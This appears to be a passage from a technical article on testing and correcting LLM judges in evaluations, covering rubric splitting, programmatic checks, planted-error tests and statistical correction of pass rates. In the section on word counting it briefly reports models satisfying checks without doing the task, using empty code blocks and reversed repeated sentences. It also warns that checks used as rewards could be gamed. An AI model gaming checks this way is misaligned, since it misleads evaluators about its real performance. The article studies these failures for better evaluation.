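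The table shows how often the judge chose the true answer with an ordinary prompt, with an advance warning about the bias, and after it reviewed its first verdict for signs of the bias and decided again.

| Judge | Citations, ordinary prompt | Citations, warning | Citations, review | Certain tone, ordinary prompt | Certain tone, warning | Certain tone, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
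| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

A confident tone rarely misled these judges, but fabricated citations often did. Across all seven biases, having the judges review their own verdicts improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. This needed no extra training and worked nearly as well when the verdict was presented as another model's.

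Self-review corrected only 28 of the 106 citation pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 first got wrong, while a prior warning corrected 62. In its review, the model typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer addressed the question. When the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", without naming the type, accuracy on citations rose by just two points.

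The test also can't show whether the judges became more discerning, because the answer with citations was always the false one. A judge that distrusted every citation would have scored 100%, but it would do badly where well-sourced answers are usually right. To rule out that kind of blanket distrust, Yin and colleagues would have needed pairs in which the true answer had the citations.

Warnings did much less for the image judges. Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence instructions on ten of them:

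| Instruction to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 77.5% |
| Persuasive explanation, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 88.7% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 85.7% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 86.7% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 88.3% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 88.8% |
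| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 88.2% |

The best instruction recovered 6 of the 16 points lost, mostly by making the judges stricter. It helped Gemma 3 12B a lot but didn't help InternVL3.5-8B. The difference from the text experiment may come from the task, the judges or their reasoning settings. Hiding the explanation removes the shift completely. That is a sensible choice when only the final answer counts, but it isn't possible when the judge must also grade the explanation.

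### When confidence is evidence

A judge shouldn't ignore explanations and confidence altogether. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a good legal judge must be open to persuasion, but not unduly so. The same applies here, since a judge has good reason to accept an answer if its derivation is sound and to doubt it if the derivation is faulty.

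Confident wording is evidence of correctness only if the writer uses it more often when right than when wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it sounds certain in 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. An answer that sounds certain is then correct 60% of the time (0.9 / 1.5), and a hesitant one only 20% (0.1 / 0.5). A judge that used this cue sensibly would get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But if the model sounds certain in 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, its tone carries no information about correctness, and a judge that relies on it only becomes more lenient.

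The image experiment was of the second kind, because every answer came with a supporting explanation whether it was right or wrong. Many language models probably come close to this, since they can argue fluently for both right and wrong answers. A useful cue may also disappear if developers use the judge's scores as rewards, because training then encourages the model to sound certain every time.

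Expert names and citations need a similar distinction. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of misleading cues in news, separates authority that replaces evidence from authority that accompanies it. In its first example, a "leading nutrition expert" only warns that a formula is dangerous. In its second, the same expert gives the reader something to check by reporting a 12% increase in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people in a published study.

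Specific details do not guarantee that a claim is true, however, because a model can invent them as easily as it can invent an expert. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), seven models made more errors when a claim came with a citation, whether real or fabricated, and the prestige of the journal hardly mattered. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. *Belief in Authority* (2026) points out that experiments with inserted citations are somewhat artificial, so these figures may not apply to ordinary answers.

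## Which checks to take away from the judge

A confident tone or an invented citation can't make a program miscount words, so evaluation designers can avoid some blind spots by having programs check hard constraints. The judge still assesses the criteria that require understanding, and a second judge or a different kind of evidence sometimes helps with those.

### Dividing a rubric

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, tested how well models follow the long instructions that developers write for AI agents. Their 707 instructions contain 8,415 constraints, which they check in three ways:

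- A program checks constraints such as a required keyword.
- For a constraint such as a minimum length for the abstract, a language model first finds the abstract and a program then counts its words.
- A judge alone assesses constraints such as style.

GPT-4o chose the method for each constraint and wrote the scripts, and people then reviewed and corrected them. Some constraints apply only under a condition. For example, an answer might have to contain a keyword if it exceeds 100 words. The evaluation first tests the condition and skips the constraint if the condition doesn't hold.

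A designer can divide any rubric in a similar way:

1. Split criteria that combine several requirements. "A friendly abstract of at most 150 words" becomes a word limit and a criterion about tone.
2. Remove or reword criteria that nobody could decide from the text being graded. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, removed 462 criteria about earlier turns of a conversation because they graded only the final response.
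3. Write each condition as a check of its own.
4. Give a criterion to a program if two programmers working from its written definition would always get the same verdict.
5. If reading is needed only to find the relevant passage, have a model copy out the passage and a program check it.
6. Leave the rest to the judge.

Suppose an assistant has to write a report for a town's residents about a trial bus route. Its data sheet lists three costs: $21,500, $17,900 and $8,600. The finished report has 480 words and reads well.

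| Criterion | Checked by | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the operator, Northline | Program | Finds the name | Pass |
| Has a table of contents if longer than 500 words | Program | Counts 480 words | Does not apply |
| Abstract has at most 150 words | Model, then program | Model copies out the abstract, program counts 156 words | Fail |
| States the correct total cost | Model, then program | Model finds $48,200, program adds up the costs and gets $48,000 | Fail |
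| Is clear to readers who know nothing about transport | Judge | Reads the report | Pass |

The report fails by six words and $200, small errors that a judge could easily overlook in a fluent text. The model can still make a mistake when copying the abstract. A program can check that the copied text appears word for word in the report, which would catch a paraphrase but not a missing last sentence.

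The designer also has to decide how to count the criterion that doesn't apply. If the designer leaves it out, as AgentIF does, the report meets two of four criteria (50%). If the designer counts it as met, the report meets three of five (60%).

### Programs written by language models

Writing a program for every constraint takes time, especially when each instruction is different. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automated the work in a system called NSVIF:

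1. A language model lists the constraints in an instruction and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. It classifies each constraint as logical or semantic, which roughly corresponds to hard and soft.
3. It writes a Python program for each logical constraint and a short judge prompt for each semantic one.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results into one verdict.

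For the bus report, the formula would be `operator AND (long → contents) AND short abstract AND correct total AND clear`. The part in brackets is false only if the report is long and has no table of contents, so a 480-word report satisfies it. The output includes the constraint that failed and the program or judge's response that led to the verdict.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 answers with labels for each constraint. It significantly outperformed judges that assessed the answers directly, and its explanations helped models correct their answers without further training.

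Z3 guarantees only that the results are combined correctly. The verdict can still be wrong if the model misreads the instruction or writes a faulty word counter. When a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If they all fail, a judge assesses the constraint instead. The judge may then be counting words again, so the number of such cases is worth recording. A program that runs but counts incorrectly doesn't trigger a repair.

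Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start from answers already labelled as right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python checks, which a search then improves over 20 rounds. In each round, the system picks the set with the highest value of

F1 + α × exploration − β × number of checks + γ × feasibility.

The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. One model call then diagnoses the set's errors from examples, and another writes up to three revised sets. Each final set contains one to six checks.

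The table shows F1 scores for checks written by two of the five models tested. The checks were developed on GPT-4.1's answers and then applied unchanged to answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Task | GPT-5.4: first set | GPT-5.4: final set | GPT-5.4: final set, other model's answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro: first set | Gemini 3.1 Pro: final set | Gemini 3.1 Pro: final set, other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
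| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 46.7 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 38.6 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Function calls (ComplexFuncBench) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions (Ai2's IFBench) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The search improved the checks by up to 55.0 points, but their starting scores were low. On function calls, GPT-5.4's first set also scored 49.7 on the other model's answers, as did the first sets of three other models. This suggests that these sets gave every answer the same verdict.

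The final scores on GPT-4.1's answers are also optimistic, because they come from the best run on the same answers that guided the search. The test on the second model's answers is stricter, but it uses the same questions, so it doesn't show how well the checks would work on new questions.

These checks may also predict correctness without testing it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can reject 3.5, but unless it solves the problem, it has to accept most wrong whole numbers in that range. Such a check is useful for filtering answers but would be risky as a training reward, since a model could learn to pass it without solving the problem.

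### What counts as a word or a sentence

A program gives the same text the same verdict every time, so if its rule is wrong, its errors don't average out either. Take a list with two items, "1. Dr. Lee pays $3.50 a day." and "2. The well-known route is free." Simple counting rules give very different results:

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Words: everything between spaces | 13 |
| Words: the same, without the list numbers | 11 |
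| Words: without the list numbers, and with hyphens separating words | 12 |
| Sentences: each ends at a full stop followed by a space or a line break | 5 |
| Sentences: as a reader would count them | 2 |
| Whole numbers: every unbroken run of digits | 4 |

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had to deal with such problems in a benchmark that checks answers only with programs. The benchmark has 36 types of constraint and ran 369,753 checks on answers from 15 models. Its instructions define a word as anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. They don't define a sentence, although many of the constraints depend on sentences.

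Vasileva excluded some combinations of constraints in advance because they would have produced wrong verdicts no matter how well the model answered. The checks for numbers counted list markers such as "1." as whole numbers, and the checks for sentences found none in JSON, a data format without ordinary prose. Code blocks stayed in the text that the programs checked, so a rule that counts everything between spaces as a word would also count code.

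A faulty sentence counter affects every check that uses it. In Vasileva's data, failures to write the right number of sentences often occurred with failures to spell a word with the sentences' first letters (a correlation of 0.50). The models' own mistakes probably caused most of this overlap, but an error in the program that splits the text into sentences would also affect both checks.

Models also satisfied some rules without doing what the user wanted. One constraint requires a certain number of code blocks. The check's description requires them to have content, but 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty ones. Another constraint requires sentence lengths to mirror each other, and in 19.4% of the passes the model had repeated its sentences in reverse order.

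Errors can also occur before any check runs. Vasileva told the models to put their answers between special tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program graded the whole response, including any reasoning, so this one mistake could cause failures on unrelated constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by the share of answers that met every constraint, but eleventh by the share of individual constraints met.

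A correct verdict can be ambiguous too. Of 5,267 failures to avoid a forbidden letter, 989 were refusals in which the model said the task was infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. In another 210, the model used the letter while restating the rule.

ComplexIF gives an example where the result depends on what counts as a word. Each sentence of a poem had to begin with the last word of the previous sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program rejected the poem. The poem would have passed if the program had split words at hyphens.

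Checking programs also change. After Xu and colleagues updated theirs to the latest version, the reference answers to three tasks no longer passed. They had also dropped a constraint on nested bullet points because the program checking it rejected any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet, including answers that used asterisks for bold text.

A written definition of what to count should cover hyphens, list numbers, headings, tables, code blocks and abbreviations. The instruction to the model should contain the same definition the program uses, since otherwise the model may fail for following a different but reasonable convention.

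### Changing the judge in ComplexIF

ComplexIF, from November 2026, shows how much the choice of judge matters for the criteria left to a judge. It has 1,245 tasks with format constraints, all checked by programs, and 1,471 tasks with rubrics. Programs check 2,044 of the 10,003 rubric criteria, and judges check the other 7,959. Three judges graded the same answers from 14 models. The table shows the share of rubric tasks on which a model met every criterion.

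| Model graded | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

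The choice of judge changed a model's score by 5.0 to 8.7 points but hardly changed the ranking (rank correlations of at least 0.97). Comparing scores from different judges can still reverse the order of two models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 74.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 71.7% with GPT-5.5 as the judge, yet all three judges rank Gemini 3.1 Pro higher.

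The three pairs of judges agreed on 93% to 95% of individual criteria. Most of this agreement would occur by chance, because each judge passes about 90% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). With 94.5% observed agreement and about 85% chance agreement, kappa is about 0.63. Across the three pairs, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.64.

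When a task requires a model to meet every criterion, small differences on each criterion produce a larger difference in the task score. A model that independently meets each of seven criteria with probability 0.94 passes the task 65% of the time. At 0.95, it passes 70% of the time. A slightly more lenient judge can therefore raise the score by several points.

Xu and colleagues recommend checking format constraints with programs, using judges for the rest, and paying more attention to the ranking than to the scores. They average three judges' scores and compare models only when the same judges scored them. This is sensible advice for comparing models, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know whether a product follows its rules 70% or 80% of the time. Agreement between the judges also doesn't show that they were right.

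### When a second judge helps

A second judge helps if it is right where the first is wrong. Suppose three judges each get 20% of the verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. Suppose instead that all three get the same 12% of cases wrong and err independently, with probability 1/11, on the rest. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority vote is wrong 14% of the time.

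*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested how far judges of different designs repeat one another's errors. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. The team compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

The LLM judges repeated Jev's most confident errors even more often than the Decider's, in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the judges' errors were independent of Jev's, they would have repeated about half. More reasoning didn't reduce the overlap, and more expensive models still repeated 94.8%. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because on the panels with several human raters, the raters had disagreed in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

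Shared errors limit how much a cascade can improve accuracy. In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything and passes its uncertain cases to a more expensive one. This is more accurate than using the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge makes fewer errors on the cases it keeps than the expensive one would. With Jev first and an inexpensive LLM judge second, the best cascade was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the team chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. A panel of judges never did significantly better than its most accurate member.

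Cascades that started with Jev matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost on seven of the nine test sets. Jev's verdicts on all nine sets cost about six cents, while those of the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much.

Replacing a judge is sometimes better than adding one. On essays by language learners, the Decider was right 47.1% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 29.8%. Gemini was right in only 9.4% of the cases the Decider got wrong, so adding it could correct few of the Decider's errors. Asking the Decider for a score instead of a label raised its accuracy to 51.0%, higher than any cascade.

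A designer can use a small labelled sample to estimate how much adding a second judge could help. If the first judge is wrong in 20% of cases and the second is right in a tenth of those, even a perfect rule for choosing between them would raise accuracy by only two percentage points. Using several judges helps more with problems that differ between judges, such as random error, unusual strictness or a preference for their own output.

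### Problems that the judge cannot solve

For very hard mathematics there may be no reference answer, and all the available judges may miss the same flaw. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a solution helps a model solve related problems whose answers are known, and calls the result Consequence-Based Utility.

One of their problems asks for a number associated with an algebraic structure, the Coxeter group of type D8. The correct answer is 11,504. One wrong solution starts well but counts the wrong kind of object and gets 170. A related question asks for the corresponding number for another group, E7, where the answer is known. A model that follows the wrong solution is likely to count the wrong objects again and get E7 wrong too.

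The method has four steps:

1. Collect one or more related problems with known answers.
2. Give a model the original problem and one candidate solution as an example.
3. Have the model attempt each related problem several times.
4. Score the candidate by the share of attempts that reach the known answer.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of two related problems and gets 11 of the 16 right with candidate A but 5 with candidate B. The scores are 0.69 and 0.31, so A is more likely to be correct, though 0.69 is not the probability that it is. The method doesn't require a judge to find the flaw in B.

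Son and colleagues tested this on 70 research-level problems written by university mathematicians, who also supplied 122 related problems. Each original problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, four of which were correct. The table shows how often the top-scoring solution was correct. A random choice would be correct about half the time. The table also shows the AUC, the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one.

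| Model used | Top solution correct: judge | Top solution correct: utility | AUC: judge | AUC: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

Each model was also run 64 times as a judge, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement was largest on problems the models could almost never solve themselves.

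Utility was also less affected by presentation. The experts' solutions were often short, and GPT-OSS-120B as a judge scored them above the average wrong solution on only 49% of the problems, while utility did so on 83%. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had scored above average and utility had scored below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 31% relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions.

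The two methods can complement each other. For Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier predicted correctness with about 73% accuracy from utility alone and 80% from utility and the judge's score together.

Utility works poorly if the related problems are too easy, because the model then solves them whichever solution it sees. On a set of contest problems, the judge's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for utility. If the related problems are too hard, the model fails every time. The method may also favour a solution with a sound approach but an error in the last line, since the approach would still help on other problems.

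The main cost is finding the related problems. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each set of a problem, its variants and their solutions. They also had Gemini 3 Pro write variants and kept only those for which three leading models agreed on the answer. Utility again did much better than the judge, but this evidence is weaker because a judge had also labelled the candidate solutions.

### What each remedy costs

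The remedies address different blind spots, and some require far more resources than others. The table includes search, reference answers and proof checkers from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Errors it addresses | Preparation | Model calls for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | Miscounting, format, adding up points | A written definition, code and tests | None |
| Model extracts, program checks | Miscounting in a passage, wrong totals | The same, plus an extraction prompt | One per criterion |
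| NSVIF | The same errors, when every instruction is different | Little | Several |
| AutoPyVerifier | Errors that leave detectable signs in the answer | Labelled answers and about 40 model calls for one search | Few or none |
| Several judges | Random error, one judge's strictness or self-preference | A labelled sample to test for shared errors | One per judge and criterion |
| Search or reference answer | False facts | A search tool or correct answers | One or two |
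| Proof checker | Flawed proofs | A formal statement and a formal proof | None for the check itself |
| Consequence-Based Utility | Flawed solutions to problems the judge can't solve | Related problems with known answers | Eight or more attempts |

Dividing the rubric first also means the other remedies need fewer calls. A judge that assesses the five criteria for the bus report one at a time needs 5,000 calls for 1,000 reports. After the division, two criteria need no calls, two need one extraction call each per report, and the last needs one judge call per report, for a total of 3,000. Using three judges for the last criterion brings the total back to 5,000.

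Consequence-Based Utility takes too much computation for routine grading. With 64 attempts for each of nine candidate solutions, one problem takes 576 attempts. Son and colleagues found that eight attempts per candidate gave scores within 0.05 of the 64-attempt result on average, which reduces the total to 72. Running 72 attempts may be worthwhile for a research problem that would otherwise take an expert's time.

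## How to test a judge with planted errors and correct its scores

Programs can't check every criterion, so designers need to know how often the judge is wrong on the rest. They can plant known errors in good answers and see whether the judge detects them. They can also use the judge's error rates and the share of answers it passed to estimate how many answers are correct. That estimate is reliable only if the judge is fairly accurate and its error rates hold for the model being graded.

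### Planted errors in 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five judges of the time with planted errors. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts, then rewrote its answers to include 22 types of error, such as misspellings, wrong names and numbers, ignored formatting rules and miscalculations. This produced 1,884 answers with errors. Another 516 rewrites, many of them paraphrases, left the quality unchanged, so a judge had no reason to mark them down.

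The first four columns of figures show the share of errors that the judge missed. The last shows the share of harmless rewrites that it didn't penalise.

| Judge and method | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless rewrites not penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, score and explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, score with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
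| GPT-4 Turbo, original and rewrite side by side | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, score with the original as reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B, score with the original as reference | 3% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 13% |

When GPT-4 Turbo gave a score and an explanation, it missed 23% of miscalculations and 44% of wrong final answers that followed correct working. It also missed 59% of wrong numbers in factual answers and 58% of ignored formatting rules. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but designers can test current models the same way.

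The other columns should be read alongside the last one. In the reference tests, a judge missed an error if it gave full marks to a flawed answer. Llama 3 70B missed at most 5% of the errors, but that doesn't necessarily make it the best judge, because it rarely gave full marks to any answer and withheld them from 87% of the harmless rewrites.

Some of GPT-4 Turbo's successes may also have been luck. With the first method, it lowered the score for 43% of the writing errors, but it also changed the score for 29% of the harmless rewrites. The rubric reduced these figures to 15% and 4%, possibly because its scale ran only from 1 to 3, so a small error might not lower the score by a whole point. A scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly.

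### Planted errors that vanish or change

A language model asked to plant an error doesn't always do so. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes planted the wrong kind of error, or described an error that it hadn't put into the answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues therefore had graduate students check every rewrite. Without this check, a judge that correctly accepts an unchanged answer appears to have missed an error.

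*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a large effect that wasn't real and was created by such a fault. DeepSeek wrote one correct and one false answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, and three judges had to pick the correct one. GLM-5.2 chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. A smaller run of 50 texts had shown the same weakness. When Gemini wrote the answers instead, GLM chose correctly 100% of the time, so the problem seemed to be how GLM handled DeepSeek's Turkish.

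The real cause was a software setting that limited both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens. This was enough for the verdicts, which need only one letter, but it cut off DeepSeek's answers after about two words. None of the "false answers" was usable, as 81.0% were the start of a filler phrase such as "of course", 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı raised the limit, GLM chose correctly in all 80 cases retested.

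The cut-off answers also made DeepSeek appear to prefer plain text, when it actually preferred bullet points. Ballı asked the judges to choose between two copies of a correct answer, one of which began with a bullet point. DeepSeek chose the bulleted copy 43% of the time when the Turkish answers had one or two words, but 81% of the time when they had more than 15.

Ballı found the fault by reading the answers. A larger sample, a replication and a controlled comparison all failed to reveal it because they covered only the judges' verdicts.

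Errors planted by a script are easier to check. Ballı wrote a script that changed the first number in each of 50 sentences and made it skip 20 of them without reporting it. Comparing each sentence with its original revealed all 20. This was certain to work, but the check takes almost no effort and would have caught the 12.2% of supposedly false answers that repeated the correct one. It shows only that the text changed, so replacing "0.5" with "1/2" would pass. The script also has to confirm that the new value is incorrect.

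If a language model plants the errors, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. If a share f of the items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty item among n is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Reading 15 items therefore gives a 99.5% chance of seeing a fault that affects 30% of the set, but only a 54% chance of seeing one that affects 5%. A small sample is enough to catch a broken set-up but can miss occasional failures. To find those, it makes sense to also read every altered answer that the judge accepted, since some may not contain the planted error.

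### A test set for the three blind spots

A designer can test counting, calculation and false facts with matched pairs of answers that differ only in the planted error.

| Blind spot | Answer to accept | Answer to reject | Check of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A 195-word summary, where the limit is 200 words | The same summary with a ten-word sentence added | A program counts the words |
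| Calculation | "The floor is 4.2 × 3.5 = 14.7 square metres, so tiles at $20 per square metre cost $294." | The same text with 14.9 and $298 | A program recalculates both figures |
| False facts | "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." | "The Danube flows into the Adriatic Sea." | A person looks up the fact |

For word limits, the test texts should exceed the limit by different amounts, such as 1, 5, 10 and 30 words. Small overruns are the easiest to miss. The set also needs texts just below the limit, because a judge that overcounts will reject them.

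The calculation in the table uses the wrong area to work out the price. A second version should keep 14.7 and change only the price, to $298, so that it contradicts the line before it. A test with only contradictory figures would be too easy, since strong models' mistakes are often less obvious.

The true and false statements about each fact should sound equally confident. Better still, each statement can appear in a confident and a hesitant version, which gives four texts per fact. If the judge accepts the confident version more often for both true and false statements, tone is influencing its verdicts. The facts should come from the subject of the real evaluation, because almost any current judge can correctly assess statements about common knowledge, such as where the Danube ends.

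The judge should see the answers one at a time, in random order, and with the same prompt as in the real evaluation. If it saw both answers in a pair together, the changed figure would stand out.

Half of the set consists of untouched answers, which show whether the judge is too strict. A few harmless rewrites, such as a paraphrase or a different layout, test whether it penalises anything unusual.

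Planted errors are good for finding blind spots, but the share that a judge catches is not its TNR on ordinary answers, because real mistakes may be subtler and they come in different proportions. To correct a judge's scores, the designer needs human labels for a random sample of real answers.

### Sample sizes

If a judge rejects a share r of n wrong answers, the 95% margin of error on its true negative rate (TNR) is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). Estimating a TNR near 80% to within 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 wrong answers. A margin of 10 points requires 62, and a margin of 3 points requires 683.

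These numbers apply to each rate separately. Correct answers don't help to estimate the TNR, and testing three blind spots with 246 wrong answers each takes 738 in total. Several errors planted in the same text, or several runs on the same answer, give less information than the same number of different answers. Doddapaneni and colleagues had only 49 to 149 errors of each type, so the margins on their rates for single types reach 14 points.

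Wrong answers are often rare in a random sample. In the study of programming feedback described earlier, only 7.6% of the comments were invalid. At that rate, people would have to label about 3,200 comments to find 246 invalid ones.

A judge that catches every planted error may still miss errors in other work. A judge that misses 5% of errors has a 4.6% chance of catching 60 out of 60 (0.95⁶⁰), so a perfect score on 60 errors is still compatible with a miss rate near 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a judge misses none of n planted errors, its miss rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses.

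### From the pass rate to the true rate

Let t be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes correct answers at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate 1 − TNR, so

p = t × TPR + (1 − t) × (1 − TNR).

For example, a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, roughly the rates of most judges in the programming study, might grade 1,000 answers from each of two models. The first model gets 600 right, and the judge passes 576 of these and 300 of the 400 wrong ones, so the model appears to score 87.6%. The second gets 700 right, and the judge passes 672 of these and 225 of the 300 wrong ones, so the model appears to score 89.7%. Both scores are far too high, and the gap between the models appears to be 2.1 points when it is really 10.

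Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

t = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

For the first model, the corrected score is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21, or 60%. A pass rate of 99% would give a corrected score of 114%, which is impossible and a sign that the rates are wrong for these answers.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The team tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs, and the team estimated its error rates from a tenth of the human votes. The raw win rates of all six models were biased, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. However, the corrected estimates were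 less precise, with average 95% confidence intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

The method also works with more than two labels. The designer then estimates how often the judge gives each verdict to items with each true label. This requires enough examples of every label, which are hard to collect when a label is as rare as "partial" is in MCJudgeBench.

### When the denominator is small

The denominator TPR + TNR − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the measured rates. With a J of 0.21, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected score.

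Suppose the judge grades n answers, and people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers to measure its error rates. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

The table applies this formula to a model whose true score is 60%. Each judge grades 1,000 answers, and people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure its rates. In the last row, people label 200 of the model's answers without a judge.

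| Method | J | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 0.21 | ±22 points |
| Judge with TPR 90%, TNR 70% | 0.60 | ±10 points |
| Judge with TPR 95%, TNR 95% | 0.90 | ±5 points |
| 200 human labels, no judge | – | ±7 points |

The first judge's corrected scores are too uncertain to tell a model at 60% from one at 70%. Having the judge grade more answers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

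### When error rates differ between models

Judges often miss more errors in stronger models' answers, so error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Using one model's rates for every model saves labelling, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

Suppose two models both have a true score of 70%. The judge's TPR is 96% for both, but its TNR is 25% for the first and 15% for the second, whose mistakes are more convincing. The judge therefore passes 89.7% of the first model's answers and 92.7% of the second's. If the designer corrects both scores with a TNR of 25%, the first model gets its true score of 70% but the second gets 84%, so the correction increases the second model's false lead from 3 points to 14.

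In general, if the rates come from model B, the bias in model A's corrected score is

[t_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) − (1 − t_A) × (TNR_A − TNR_B)] / J_B.

A better judge, with a TPR of 95% for both models and a TNR of 95% for the first and 85% for the second, would leave a false lead of only 3 points after the correction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made matters worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It rejected only 39.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 34.8% of Gemma's (its TNR for each model).

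| Estimate | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each corrected with its own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
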